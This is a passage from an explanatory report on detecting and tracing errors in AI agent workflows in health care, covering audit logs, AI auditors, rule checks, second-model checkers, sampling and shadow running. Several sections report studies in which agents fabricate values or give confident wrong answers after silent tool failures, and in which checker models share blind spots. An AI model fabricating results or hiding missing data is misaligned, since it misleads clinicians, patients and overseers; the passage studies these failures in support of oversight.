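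Zhu and Pu also gave the models logs that fitted two different origins, so the right answer was that the evidence was insufficient. Two of the five models named a single origin every time, even when explicitly told to check whether the evidence was sufficient. If the manager asks an AI model which step was at fault, she may get a confident answer that the log cannot support.

Fuller records can make some failures much easier to trace. In 120 simulated runs with planted faults, Shah and Kathrotia could identify the step where the fault began in 16.7% of cases from a log of tool calls alone, and in 98.3% with records of everything that moved between the agent's working text, its memory and the outside world. They designed both the faults and the records meant to catch them, so the higher figure is close to a best case. They also cite a study in which other researchers replayed existing agent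 logs. Those logs rarely included approvals and never included the time of an event, so they would probably not show which manager signed off the batch and could not show when.

### An AI auditor that has to cite its evidence

A manager needs a way to check an AI auditor's diagnosis of a problem. Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, built an auditor that must report each problem in a fixed format: the point where the agents' work went wrong, how that led to the harm, and the logged steps that support each claim. A program then checks that every cited step exists.

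The simulated workflows are ordinary office processes. In one, a finance manager says in a meeting that he personally favours an 18% discount, but the pricing committee has not approved it. A summary omits the lack of approval, the customer database records the request as reviewed, and the final email tells the customer that the discount is approved. As with the mother's diabetes, this omission changes the meaning of everything that follows.

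The researchers gave the auditor 100 logs, 44 of which contained a planted failure. Using GPT-5.6 Sol, the auditor found all 44, and 80 of its 81 findings cited steps that the program could locate. When the same model wrote free text instead of using the fixed format, it found 43 of the failures, but only 42 of its 87 findings had citations that the program could locate. The fixed format therefore made the findings much easier to check but had little effect on how many failures the model found.

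A citation may lead to a real step that doesn't support the claim, so Ma and colleagues assess support separately. For example, a finding about the diabetes code could correctly cite the output of step 2 but misread it.

The number of failures the auditor finds also depends heavily on the model it uses. With the same format, DeepSeek V4 Pro found all 44 failures, Kimi K2.6 found 41, and Grok 4.20 Reasoning found only 18. An organisation that changed models to save money could lose more than half of its detections while its reports looked the same.

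The auditor also filed at least one finding on 33 of the 56 logs in which the researchers had planted no problem. Some of these findings may be real problems rather than false alarms, but somebody has to check them. If the auditor behaved the same way on 10,000 letters, it would flag all 585 faulty ones and about 5,500 of the rest, and the practice would have to reread more than half of its letters. The auditor is therefore more useful for the manager's problem, where a patient has already rung up, than for searching all the letters.

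### Legal duties to keep logs

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Ojewale and colleagues say the aim is to let regulators verify that a system operated in line with its intended purpose. Article 19 requires providers, the companies that put such systems on the market, to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Article 26 places the same duty on deployers, the organisations that use the systems.

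These duties do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists individually, such as deciding who is eligible for public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, including many medical devices. Software that only files and codes letters may fall into neither group.

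In the United States, the Security Rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) requires health care providers, insurers and their contractors to record and examine activity in systems that hold electronic health information. They must also give each user a unique identifier and regularly review the activity records. When an AI agent works under a clinician's login, it undermines the purpose of the unique identifier because the log no longer separates the clinician's actions from the software's.

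The laws on both sides of the Atlantic leave most of the limits described above in place:

- **Content.** The AI Act lists specific fields only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, where the log must include who verified the results. For other high-risk systems, a provider might comply without linking each code to the line it came from. HIPAA's rule does not list fields either.
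- **Time.** Six months can be too short. Suppose an AI system adds a false penicillin allergy to a patient's record in May. Nobody may question it until she needs an antibiotic the following winter, when the log may be gone.
- **Purpose.** Organisations examine HIPAA logs mostly for improper access. An authorised account that adds a false diagnosis to the right patient's record has broken no access rule, so a reviewer who looks for intruders will pass over it.
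- **Reading.** Article 26 also requires deployers to monitor the system and to assign competent people to oversee it. It does not require evidence that those people read what they approved.

### The comparison with human record-keeping

Defenders of AI workflows can reply that critics of audit logs hold software to a higher standard than people. When a clerk codes a letter by hand, the record system stores her name, the time and the code. It doesn't store which sentence she relied on, whether she read to the end, or whether she knew the difference between a patient's diagnosis and a relative's. If she mistakes a mother's diagnosis for the patient's, her manager will find less evidence of how it happened than a well-designed AI workflow would provide.

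People's own explanations are unreliable too. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) described an experiment in which shoppers chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They tended to choose the pair on the far right, but said they chose it for its quality and denied that its position had influenced them. When a clerk says "the letter documented diabetes," her explanation may be a reconstruction, much like a model's reasoning trace.

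Records of software's work also take up little storage. Shah and Kathrotia's average 524 bytes each, so recording all six steps for 120 letters a day would take less than 0.4 megabytes daily, not counting the letters. The manager can also run the same letter through the system ten times, or replace "mother" with "father", to see whether the error recurs. She can't test a clerk this way, because the clerk will remember the letter and knows that someone is watching.

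The argument is sound about what software could record, but weaker as a description of current systems. Chen and colleagues found failures that nobody could reliably trace from the available outputs, and the replayed agent logs lacked times and approvals. A practice has the advantage of better records only if the system it bought keeps them and lets the practice see them.

The comparison also understates what people record. A doctor who diagnoses diabetes normally writes down the blood test behind the diagnosis, because doctors are expected to give a reason that colleagues can check. The false code in the letter example has no such test behind it, so a colleague might doubt it. A clerk's memory is fallible, but she sometimes remembers things no log would record, such as that the letter was hard to read or that she had meant to ask someone about it.

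An AI model that misunderstands family history can make the same error in every letter at every practice that uses the product, whereas a clerk makes it only in the letters she codes, and a colleague who covers for her may notice. Tracing errors forward is therefore much more important for the model, and the AI workflow would have the larger problem even if each letter were equally traceable.

The London case shows that access to evidence can matter more than whether the evidence exists. The explanation that the reviewer got distracted came out even though no ordinary log would have shown it. Anima did not share any detailed records it may have had of how its tool produced the false diagnosis, so the patient learned more about the human error than about the software error.

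## Keeping errors visible while the workflow runs

By the time the practice manager opened the logs, the patient already had a false diagnosis and an invitation to eye screening. Measures built into the workflow can stop such an error earlier, or mark it so that staff check it before acting on it. Some run without staff, such as a program that rejects an impossible dose. Others determine when the clerk has to review something and what she sees. Researchers have tested several of the automatic measures in controlled experiments, mostly outside health care. The advice on approvals and provisional entries is based largely on judgement.

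### Program checks on each step

A program can check a step's output against fixed rules in a fraction of a second, and it applies them the same way to the 120th letter as to the first.

| Check | Error it catches | Similar error it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| The name, date of birth and patient number match the record | A letter filed under another patient | A relative's disease listed as the patient's own |
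| The code exists and is current | A retired or mistyped code | A valid code for the wrong disease |
| The dose is within the usual range | 50 mg of the blood pressure drug amlodipine instead of 5 mg | 10 mg instead of 5 mg |
| The number of drugs equals the number in the letter's drug list | A missing drug | One drug in place of another |

The diabetes error passes all four checks. The patient and the code are valid, and even counting the diseases would not reveal the error, because the letter mentions two and step 2 lists two.

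A more specific rule could catch it, such as holding every new diagnosis of diabetes unless the record contains a supporting blood test. Suppose the test is missing for a fifth of the 500 correct diagnoses because the hospital did it and never sent the result. The rule would then hold 100 correct entries along with the 5 false ones, or slightly more than one a day. Checking these would take little time, but someone has to anticipate the error and write a similar rule for every diagnosis that matters.

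Other rules need no medical knowledge. Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, studied online services that ignore part of a request and still return a normal-looking answer. Suppose the practice's software requests the number of patients with diabetes who are over 60. The record system ignores the age condition and returns 400, the total number of patients with diabetes, which looks plausible. A program can then request the number who are 60 or under. If the result is 400 again, at least one of the counts is wrong, because the two groups should add up to 400.

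Public research services often fail to report errors in the requests they receive. Researchers sent 15 of these services requests containing plausible mistakes, such as a slightly wrong filter name. Eleven answered at least one such request without reporting an error, and one returned a count 691 times too large.

### Why a warning is not enough

A check is useful only if something happens when it fails. Dip and colleagues compared several responses to a failed check in an experiment with seven open-weight models. The models had to find out how many of 400 catalogue records met two or three conditions, but the catalogue returned wrong counts without warning.

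| Response to the faulty counts | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| No check | 74.0% |
| The agent's own model reviews each request before it runs | 73.8% |
| The check sends the agent a warning | 70.1% |
| The check sends a warning, and the agent may answer "cannot be determined" | 18.2% |
| Software withholds any count that fails the check | 1.7% |

Warnings lowered the agents' stated confidence, which averaged 1.00 on runs without faults and 0.43 after a warning. The agents usually gave the number anyway, though 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the problem. Allowing them to give no number helped some models far more than others, with error rates ranging from 0% to 59%. When the software withheld the count, no model's error rate exceeded 4%.

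When the check withholds a count, the task goes unanswered. With faults in a quarter of the tasks, agents using the check answered 67% of the tasks, and 3.3% of those answers were wrong, compared with 24.6% without the check. The check didn't reduce accuracy on tasks without faults. It was less effective against kinds of fault it wasn't designed for, with 24.5% of answers still wrong.

For the letter workflow, this suggests that a dose check should prevent step 4 from saving the dose. If the check only attaches a note, the dose may still reach the record, along with the note.

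### When to stop and when to carry on

Developers have to decide what a workflow does when a step fails. *WorkflowOps* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that sends an error message to the later steps, which may still produce partial results. The researchers chose this design to keep the work going and the failure traceable. Their tests measured whether the system answered coding, maths and reading questions correctly, so the tests don't show how well the later steps handled error messages.

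Tool failures are easier to handle when the tool reports them. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked a model for values such as a patient's latest haemoglobin result, but made the tool return nothing usable. The model never invented a value or a false excuse when the tool reported an error. It invented one or the other in 45.3% of cases when the tool reported success but had replaced the value with a redaction marker. The researchers then added one sentence to the model's instructions, requiring it to state whether the retrieval was OK or had FAILED before it answered. Across all types of failure, the fabrication rate fell from 14.10% to 0.87%.

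Telling an agent never to invent values may not help when only part of the data arrives and it looks complete. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, gave four agents 30 tasks with planted faults, for a total of 2,100 runs. Agents gave a confident wrong answer in 38.3% of runs with partial data, compared with 15.3% when the system denied them access to a file. In one run, an agent received half the rows and reported total revenue of $32,000, when the correct figure was $48,750. An instruction never to invent values reduced confident wrong answers overall but not for partial data, presumably because the agents did not know that anything was missing.

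Suppose the cardiology letter has two pages and the scanner delivers only the first. Step 2 finds three of the patient's six drugs, and step 4 marks the other three as stopped in the record. The workflow should halt here, because a later step treats missing information as a fact. It should also halt if an allergy list fails to load and the next step reads the empty list as "no allergies".

A workflow should continue after an error when the later steps don't need the missing part and everyone can see that it is missing. If the coding service is down and a letter reports suspected cancer, the workflow should send the uncoded letter to a doctor immediately. If only the diabetes code has failed a check, the blood pressure drug can still go into the record. In both cases, the workflow passes on material that is complete in itself and doesn't replace the missing part with a guess.

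Buyers can't assume that a product handles errors well. Sethi and colleagues examined the standard instructions of nine frameworks for building agents and found none that told the model what to do when a tool fails. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) lists what some frameworks offer instead, such as up to three retries or a message to the model about the error. Retrying helps if a database was briefly busy, but a scanner that delivered only one page would deliver the same page again.

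A halt can also apply to the whole workflow. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* (2026), a chapter written for the leaders of academic medical centres, recommends that an agent pause automatically when its results depart from a baseline, and that staff rehearse the pause. In the example, the faulty model update would raise new diabetes diagnoses from about 6 a day to 12. A trigger set at 12 would also cause a needless pause about once in 50 days, because the count would reach that level by chance. As before, a fault present since the first day would go unnoticed.

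### A second model as the checker

A second model could compare the cardiology letter with step 2's output. It would probably find some of the first model's random errors, such as a skipped line, but it is less likely to find an error that both models tend to make.

In Dip and colleagues' experiment, adding a separate model to judge the results made almost no difference. Even when the software blocked everything the judge rejected, 70.8% of answers were still wrong. With the same blocking in place, the figure fell to 6.1% when the judge also saw the results of the extra queries. The judge had lacked evidence, and having a second model review the same number did not provide any.

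The letter itself is evidence, so a checker at the practice would start from a better position, but it might still misread the letter. *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM)* (2025) describes a test in which researchers planted errors in a table of facts from ten documents, then had a model check the table against the documents. The model accepted nine of the ten wrong publication dates. It also missed all 40 entries that the researchers had moved to the wrong column or the wrong document, and cited page numbers to support them. The moved entries resemble the mother's diabetes recorded under the patient's name, because each fact is real but belongs elsewhere. The study tested one model on a small sample, and newer models may do better.

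The best evidence on shared blind spots comes from models that judge text. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* tested a judge whose maker says it may take negation and scope too literally. Language models explicitly told to watch for both still repeated nearly all of that judge's confident errors. A checker told to watch for family history might similarly repeat step 2's mistake.

Models from different vendors can also make correlated errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. By the formula given earlier, the three together are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. Some of this correlation may come from events that would have surprised anyone, so the correlation could be lower when models read letters.

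Even a useful checker produces false alarms that someone has to clear. With the extra evidence, Dip's judge flagged 82.4% of the faulty runs and 13.9% of the sound ones. At those rates, it would flag 482 of the 585 faulty letters and about 1,309 of the 9,415 correct ones. The clerk would have to clear about 16 false alarms a day.

Kaynar and colleagues combined a stronger second model with program checks on the final answer. This reduced confident wrong answers from 17.3% to 10.8% of runs and added 6.4 model calls per run. An earlier version only asked the model whether the answer was invented, and the model rejected correct answers almost as often as wrong ones (39 and 46 of 118 rejections). The later version used programs wherever they could check the answer, for example by recalculating a total, and used the model only for the remaining cases.

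### How often escalation rules miss a case

An escalation rule sends a case to a person when sources conflict or information is missing. In the letter example, the workflow might escalate the case if the letter gives a different date of birth from the record, if page 2 is absent, or if a recent blood test contradicts a diagnosis of diabetes. Dinc and Ardic recommend flagging conflicting findings and missing data. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, call for human escalation in agentic systems, but neither paper tests such rules.

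Experiments suggest that a rule triggered only by a visible problem can miss most of the cases it is meant for. Kaynar's second model began supervising only after an error had appeared. It never acted in 224 of 324 runs with the partial-data fault (69%), and confident wrong answers fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. Rules learned from normal results did worse still in Dip's experiment, raising an alarm less often in faulty runs (3.5%) than in sound ones (6.2%).

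Comparable figures for clinical workflows are hard to find. Utah counted how many escalations from its prescription system were unnecessary, but nobody has reported how many cases the system should have escalated but did not.

If the patient had never had a blood test for diabetes, a rule about conflicting sources would miss the diabetes error, because nothing would conflict with the letter as step 2 represents it. The stricter rule described earlier would still work, because it holds the diagnosis until a test supports it, even if no test has been done.

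### Links from each statement to its source

If the clerk can click on "type 2 diabetes" and see the sentence about the mother, she saves the time it would take to search the letter. *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* reports a pilot in which physicians who used summaries with links to the source documents often reviewed a patient's record faster, without losing accuracy. But a faster review doesn't necessarily catch more errors in the summary.

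The evidence that source links help people catch more errors is weaker. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 16 people answered factual questions with help from ChatGPT. In 11 instances, they answered correctly although ChatGPT was wrong, and in 7 of these they had checked its sources. But in 4 of the 30 instances in which they checked sources, they still gave ChatGPT's wrong answer. The study was small, and participants chose when to check, so part of the benefit may be due to careful people checking more often.

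The link's usefulness depends largely on what it displays. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) notes that AI systems' links can misrepresent the source or lead to one that doesn't exist, and that people may engage more with evidence shown beside the claim than with a link to another page. A highlighted "type 2 diabetes" would mislead the clerk if the display cut off "her mother has". She needs the whole sentence, and preferably the one before it. Chanda's study of dermatology advice showed that people are more likely to accept a wrong answer when a source seems to support it.

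A program can catch invented quotations by checking that the quoted words appear in the letter, but it can't confirm that those words support the code. AI reviewers are unreliable at this too, especially if they don't see the source. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tested AI reviewers on 45 citation errors planted in astrophysics papers, such as a changed number or a dropped condition. The best system found 46.7% of the errors, and no other found more than 26.7%.

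Links also can't reveal omissions, because a missing statement has no link. One remedy is to mark the source passages that the output does not use, as *CARE* does for medical summaries. In its preliminary test, clinicians' own detection of omissions rose from 50.4% to 60.3%, and they took no longer than before. Including the omissions that only the software had flagged brought detection to 79.0%.

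Marking sentences for review works best on short documents. *CARE* marked about 2 of 8 sentences in radiology reports, but 236 of 359 in the records behind discharge summaries, which leaves a reviewer with most of the reading. Showing only the most important candidate omissions reduces the load. In *OmitEHR* (2026), two clinicians judged the top ten candidates for each of 25 hospital summaries. Both clinicians confirmed 28.4% of them as meaningful omissions, compared with 6.8% of the candidates from a system built on an AI judge.

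### Provisional entries

Step 4 could save the diabetes code as "AI-extracted, unconfirmed" instead of as an ordinary diagnosis. The next doctor could then see that nobody has checked the entry, and the workflow could use the label to delay the eye screening, the message and the claim. The label doesn't detect errors by itself. FHIR, the data standard described in the previous section, already has a field that can mark a diagnosis as provisional.

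There seems to be no direct evidence that such labels prevent harm. The experiments with warnings suggest that a label alone will not stop an AI agent from using the entry. The practice's software would have to prevent steps 5 and 6 from acting on unconfirmed diagnoses.

Some provisional entries should take effect before anyone confirms them. If a letter reports a new penicillin allergy, prescribers should see a warning immediately, since a needless warning is less dangerous than a missing one. But an unconfirmed note that a patient is no longer allergic should have no effect until someone has checked it.

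Labels also create a backlog. If the system adds 30 unconfirmed diagnoses a day and nobody has time to review them, the record will contain 600 after 20 working days. Doctors will then start to ignore the label, or staff will confirm entries in bulk. The label can also disappear when another organisation's system imports the diagnosis without its status.

### Where to place human approval

All these measures can add to the clerk's work. In one day, she could face 16 false alarms from a second model, 30 provisional diagnoses and an approval for every booking. This would probably cause the approval fatigue described earlier. Dinc and Ardic warn that agents that report too much cause alert fatigue. Each extra check also delays patients whose letters the system has read correctly.

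The usual approach is to rank actions by their consequences and by how easily someone can reverse them. In the ranking that *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* proposes for hospitals, reading a record needs no approval, routing a message to a clinical queue has optional approval, and each clinical order or change to a list of diagnoses or drugs needs explicit approval. The chapter allows review after the fact only if the action is readily reversible, there are too many actions to review individually, and something else reliably detects unusual ones. It describes its tiers as illustrative and reports no test of them.

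Applied to the letter workflow, a ranking might look like this:

| Action | If it is wrong | Can the practice undo it? | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| File the letter | Staff look in the wrong place | Yes | Identity check only |
| Add a new diagnosis | Other people and programs act on it | Only partly, once it has spread | Clerk approves it beside the source sentence |
| Change a drug or dose | The patient may take the wrong treatment | Not once the patient has taken it | Program checks, then a pharmacist or doctor approves |
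| Book a screening | A wasted appointment | Yes, before the visit | Wait for approval of the diagnosis |
| Message the patient | Worry, or a wrong decision about treatment | No | Wait for approval of the diagnosis |
| File a claim | The insurer pays for care that wasn't due | Usually, with a correction | Wait for approval of the diagnosis |

One approval then covers four actions. Suppose 30 of the day's 120 letters contain one new diagnosis each, and the clerk needs a minute to compare each diagnosis with its sentence. This takes her half an hour, as long as scrolling through the whole evening list would have taken at 15 seconds per letter. If she does it before the messages go out, most patients wait at most a few hours longer.

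No one has tested whether she would catch more errors this way. The calculation of the gain from intermediate checks suggests that she would, because she would have the source at hand, but she could still approve 30 diagnoses without reading the sentences. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* proposes setting a realistic minimum time for high-stakes reviews and tracking how often reviewers reject something. It treats a rejection rate near zero as a possible sign of rubber-stamping.

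Rankings can also be wrong. A change of address looks trivial and is easy to reverse, but a wrong one can send a cancer referral to a house the patient left years ago. A ranking of actions also leaves out the cases in which the system does nothing. If step 2 misses the cardiologist's request for an urgent scan, step 5 books no scan and the clerk receives no request for approval. The practice could treat "no action needed" as a decision that requires approval when a letter comes from certain clinics or contains words such as "urgent". That would add to the queue again, so the practice would have to decide which of these cases are risky enough for the clerk to check.

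## Finding errors after the workflow has run

Some errors will get past even well-placed checks, and the practice can find them only by reviewing finished cases. Rereading every letter would take up most of the time the system saves, so organisations usually check a sample.

### What a clean sample establishes

If reviewers check 250 randomly chosen cases and find no errors, the true error rate may still be as high as about 1.2%. At that rate, a sample of 250 would contain no errors about 5% of the time (0.988^250 ≈ 0.05), so 1.2% is called the 95% upper bound. When no errors are found, this bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases checked.

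In Utah's prescription pilot, physicians review the first 250 patients' renewals before they reach a pharmacy. *As Utah gives AI the power to prescribe some drugs* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Doctronic's founders said tens of thousands of patients could use the system in its first year. If the 250 reviews found no dangerous renewals, the 95% upper bound on the rate of dangerous renewals would be about 1.2%, or 240 of the next 20,000. If the 1,000 reviews in phase two also found none, the bound would fall to 0.24%, or 48 of 20,000.

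These bounds hold only if the physicians recognise every dangerous renewal they see. If they recognise half, both bounds double. Clean reviews give no upper bound on errors that neither the AI nor the physician can see.

The bounds also apply only to the whole mix of cases. In phase one, physicians may see only two renewals of a particular drug. If both are sound, the error rate for that drug could still be as high as 78%.

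Small samples also make pass marks less reliable. To advance to the next phase, Nolla Health, whose AI prescribes acne treatments in Utah, needs at least 95% agreement with the reviewing physicians, as Holland & Knight explains. The AI must also catch every "hard stop", a case it has to pass to a physician immediately because the patient doesn't qualify for the drug. These conditions are stricter than Doctronic's, but the first phase covers only 100 patients, too few to test them well. A system whose true agreement rate was 91%, the figure for Doctronic's first five months, would still reach 95% in about one in ten samples of 100 patients. If 10 of the 100 patients should trigger a hard stop and the system misses none, its true miss rate could still be 26%.

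### The chance of finding a fault in a sample

In phase three, Doctronic's physicians will review 5–10% of renewals each month, which the Utah Department of Commerce describes as random sampling. If a fault affects 10 renewals, a 10% sample has about a 65% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.9^10). If reviewers recognise only half of the errors they see, each faulty renewal has a 5% chance of detection, and the chance of finding at least one falls to about 40% (1 − 0.95^10).

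| Renewals affected | 10% sample, every error recognised | 10% sample, half recognised | 5% sample, half recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 5% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 65% | 40% | 22% |
| 50 | 99% | 92% | 72% |

Sampling therefore finds widespread faults well but often misses rare ones. A single detected error may also look like an isolated slip. If 10 renewals are affected, and reviewers sample 10% of all renewals and recognise half of the errors in the sample, they have a 9% chance of finding two or more, which would be enough to suggest a pattern.

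A monthly review can also come too late. A patient with a 30-day renewal may have taken every tablet before a physician reads the case.

The calculations depend on random selection. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) separates what the checked cases establish alone from what the sampling method adds. If reviewers check 10% of cases and find them all correct, they know only that between 10% and 100% of all cases are correct. Random selection justifies a narrower estimate. If the clerk picks the shortest letters because she is busy, finding no errors in them shows little about the long ones.

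### Weighting the sample towards risk

A simple random sample can include very few cases from a small, high-risk group. Suppose the Utah system renews 1,000 prescriptions in a month, 20 of them for blood thinners, and a fault affects 3 of those 20. A 10% random sample has a 27% chance of including at least one of the three. With the same 100 reviews, physicians could check all 20 blood thinner renewals and 80 of the other 980, and would see all three faulty renewals. But their chance of seeing a fault that affects 10 of the other renewals would fall from 65% to 57%.

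To estimate the overall error rate from a weighted sample, the reviewers have to correct for the weighting. If they find 2 errors among the 20 blood thinner renewals and 1 among the other 80, the raw rate is 3%. But the 80 represent 980 renewals, so the estimate for the whole month is about 1.4%.

Minimum quotas are another way to include small groups. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* used them to select 200 notes from 33 specialties at the University of California, Irvine, with at least two notes per specialty where that many existed. It sampled only notes that clinicians had edited, which suited its purpose, but an organisation looking for missed errors would also have to sample notes that nobody changed.

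Reviewers can also rank cases by the model's confidence or by a second model's rating. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) uses such scores to keep the share of errors that reviewers miss below a chosen limit with as few reviews as possible. At the practice, a limit of 20% would mean missing up to 117 of the 585 faulty letters. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) assigns more human reviews to the kinds of case where an AI judge predicts human ratings less well.

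How much does ranking help? *Auditing the Judge* (2026) gives a formula for the error rate among the cases that nobody reviews:

error rate among unreviewed cases = π × (1 − R) / (1 − b)

Here π is the error rate among all cases, R is the share of errors that are in the reviewed cases, and b is the share of cases reviewed. In a random sample, R equals b on average, so the average error rate among unreviewed cases is still π. Reviewing a random sample therefore helps estimate the error rate but prevents few errors.

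Checking the riskiest outputs first can reduce the error rate among the rest, though perhaps not by much. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) ranked AI translations from Pali, an ancient Indian language, by their risk of error. The riskiest 20% contained an estimated 40% of the major errors, and the riskiest 40% contained 63%. A panel of AI models judged which errors were major. If a ranking worked equally well on the 10,000 letters, checking the riskiest 2,000 would lower the error rate among the rest from 5.85% to about 4.4%.

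If a model confidently recorded the mother's diabetes as the patient's, it would put that letter near the bottom of the ranking. The practice therefore needs to check some randomly chosen letters among those that look safe.

### Running the system silently

In silent running, also called shadow mode, an AI system processes real cases but staff don't see its output. An NHS project described in *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* first ran its chest X-ray system this way. Radiologists worked as usual, and reviewers examined the AI's findings later. The team used the results to choose the system's settings and prepare its safety documents.

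The practice could run the letter system silently for 20 working days while the clerk codes by hand, then compare the two sets of codes for 2,400 letters. Someone would have to reread each letter where the codes differ, since the clerk can be wrong too. Mistakes made by both the system and the clerk would go unnoticed.

Twenty days may also be too short. At the earlier rate of 5 misread relatives in 10,000 letters, the trial would contain 1.2 such errors on average, with a 30% chance of containing none.

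Local testing matters because widely used systems can perform badly in a new place. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) cites an independent test of the Epic Sepsis Model, which predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Many hospitals had already adopted the model, but it had low sensitivity and could have produced many alerts.

Silent running can't show how staff will use the output. A clerk who codes every letter herself during the trial may rely on the system's codes once the system goes live. Poursoltan and colleagues note that silent running can establish local accuracy but not whether the workflow improves patients' outcomes.

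The method is also useful after release. Before switching to a new model, the practice could run both the old and new models on the same letters. The faulty update would then show up as about six letters a day in which only the new model adds diabetes. This comparison would not reveal a fault that both models share.

### Planting errors to measure the catch rate

Airport security screeners search X-ray images of bags for weapons, which they rarely encounter. To test them during normal work, software inserts images of weapons into some of the X-rays, a method called threat image projection. The software records whether the screener notices the weapon and then reveals that it was a test. The airport learns how many of the inserted weapons each screener catches, which it can't learn from real weapons because nobody knows how many go undetected.

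AI workflows in health care need a similar measure. *From authoring to editing* points out that having clinicians review AI-drafted notes works only if they are competent to review them and actually do so, and that published evidence does not establish either condition.

Suppose the practice plants five faulty entries a day in the clerk's queue for 20 days and she catches 60 of the 100. Her catch rate is then probably between 50% and 69%. With only 20 planted entries and 12 caught, the range would be 39% to 78%. If she also caught 40 real errors in that time, a 60% catch rate implies that there were about 67 and she missed about 27, which the practice could not estimate from her corrections alone.

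The estimate is reliable only if the planted errors are about as hard to find as natural ones. The tests on agents' logs showed that planted errors can be much easier to find. To make them more realistic, the practice could copy real errors from earlier audits and change the details. Planting also makes errors more common, which may keep the clerk more alert than usual.

The software must remove each planted entry before it reaches a patient's record or an insurer. The clerk should know that tests occur, but not when, and should see her results. If managers use the results mainly to punish her, she may protect herself by rejecting everything that looks unusual.

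### Control charts for overrides, escalations and reversals

A control chart plots a rate over time and marks the range in which it normally varies by chance, usually three standard deviations either side of the average. A value outside the range is a reason to investigate. Organisations can chart how often staff override the system, how often it escalates a case, and how often an appeal reverses its decision.

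Doctronic's system escalated 28% of requests in its first five months. With 1,000 requests a month, a control chart of the monthly escalation rate would have limits of about 24% and 32%. If an update lowered the rate to 20%, the chart would show the change in the first month. With 100 requests a month, the limits would be about 15% and 41%, so the same fall would be within the range expected from chance.

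A fall in escalations might mean that the system has improved or that it has stopped detecting difficult cases. In the data sheet that TechTarget quotes, the state's AI office called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system and said it was in no hurry to reduce the overcaution. An unexplained fall would therefore be a reason to review the cases the system no longer escalates.

Charts take little work to produce because the software already counts these events, but they detect only changes. They miss the effects of a rule that was wrong from the start, such as Michigan's wage averaging, because those effects are already included in the chart's average.

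Charting each source of letters separately can reveal changes that are hard to see in the overall rate. If the override rate rises from 2% to 10% for one clinic that supplies 5% of all letters, the overall rate rises only from 2% to 2.4%. But an organisation with 100 charts will get some false alarms every year and needs someone with time to check them.

### Comparing decisions with later outcomes

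Later records can reveal errors that could not be seen when the workflow ran. If a patient with a new diabetes code has a normal blood sugar test two months later, the code may be wrong. The practice could list such patients automatically and have the clerk reopen their letters.

She shouldn't simply delete the codes, because treatment may have brought a real patient's blood sugar back to normal. Poursoltan and colleagues describe the same problem in systems that predict risk. If alerts lead staff to treat patients in time, fewer of them become ill, and the alerts look less accurate even though the system is helping. Measured accuracy can also change because the mix of patients has changed. To separate these causes, researchers can compare randomly assigned groups or introduce the system in different clinics at different times.

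Patients who never return have no later test. Someone who ignores an invitation to eye screening may therefore keep the false diagnosis for years.

The agreement published by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy provides for an annual review of the system's performance and clinical outcomes. Because the agreement lasts 12 months unless the state extends it, the first review might come only at the end. Phase three adds measures of patient satisfaction and the time from request to pharmacy, but these could both be good even when a patient receives a drug that his hospital had stopped.

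### Reports from patients and claimants

Patients and claimants can report an error only if they recognise it and know whom to tell. The Utah agreement requires Doctronic to tell patients, before a renewal request, that they can complain to the state's AI office, and to give them a phone number or website. Doctronic must also pass on every complaint and report every harmful outcome "of which Participant becomes aware". The state's status page for the pilot also invites comments from the public.

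A channel for complaints works better if the system's messages give people something to check. Patients with a false diagnosis of diabetes on their record may not realise it from the message "You are due for eye screening". A better message would include the diagnosis that the workflow used, such as "Dr Patel's letter of 8 May says that you have type 2 diabetes. If this is wrong, reply NO". If such a message raised the share of affected patients who report the error from 1% to 20%, the chance of at least one report from 10 false diagnoses would rise from about 10% to 89%.

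*Beyond Time Saved* suggests adding brief questions about AI-drafted notes to the surveys that patients already receive. The surveys reach people who would not complain, but they need to see the note to judge it. People with little English, no internet access or a serious illness are also less likely to answer, so the practice should phone some of them.

### After a find

When the patient in the letter example rings about his eye screening, the practice can correct his record in a few minutes. It also has to find out which other patients' records contain the same error.

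Suppose the manager traces the fault to the change in step 2's instructions on 3 May. Since then, the practice has processed 2,400 letters, and step 2 has recorded every mention of a relative's diabetes as a diagnosis for the patient. By the earlier proportions, 120 patients now have false diagnoses, and another 120 have correct new ones. The manager first has to stop step 2 or restore its old instructions, or the number of false diagnoses will grow by about six a day while she investigates.

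A search for new diabetes codes finds 240 patients. If the system has not stored the sentence each code came from, the clerk has to open 240 letters, which takes 12 hours at three minutes each. If each code links to its sentence, she can read all 240 sentences in about four hours.

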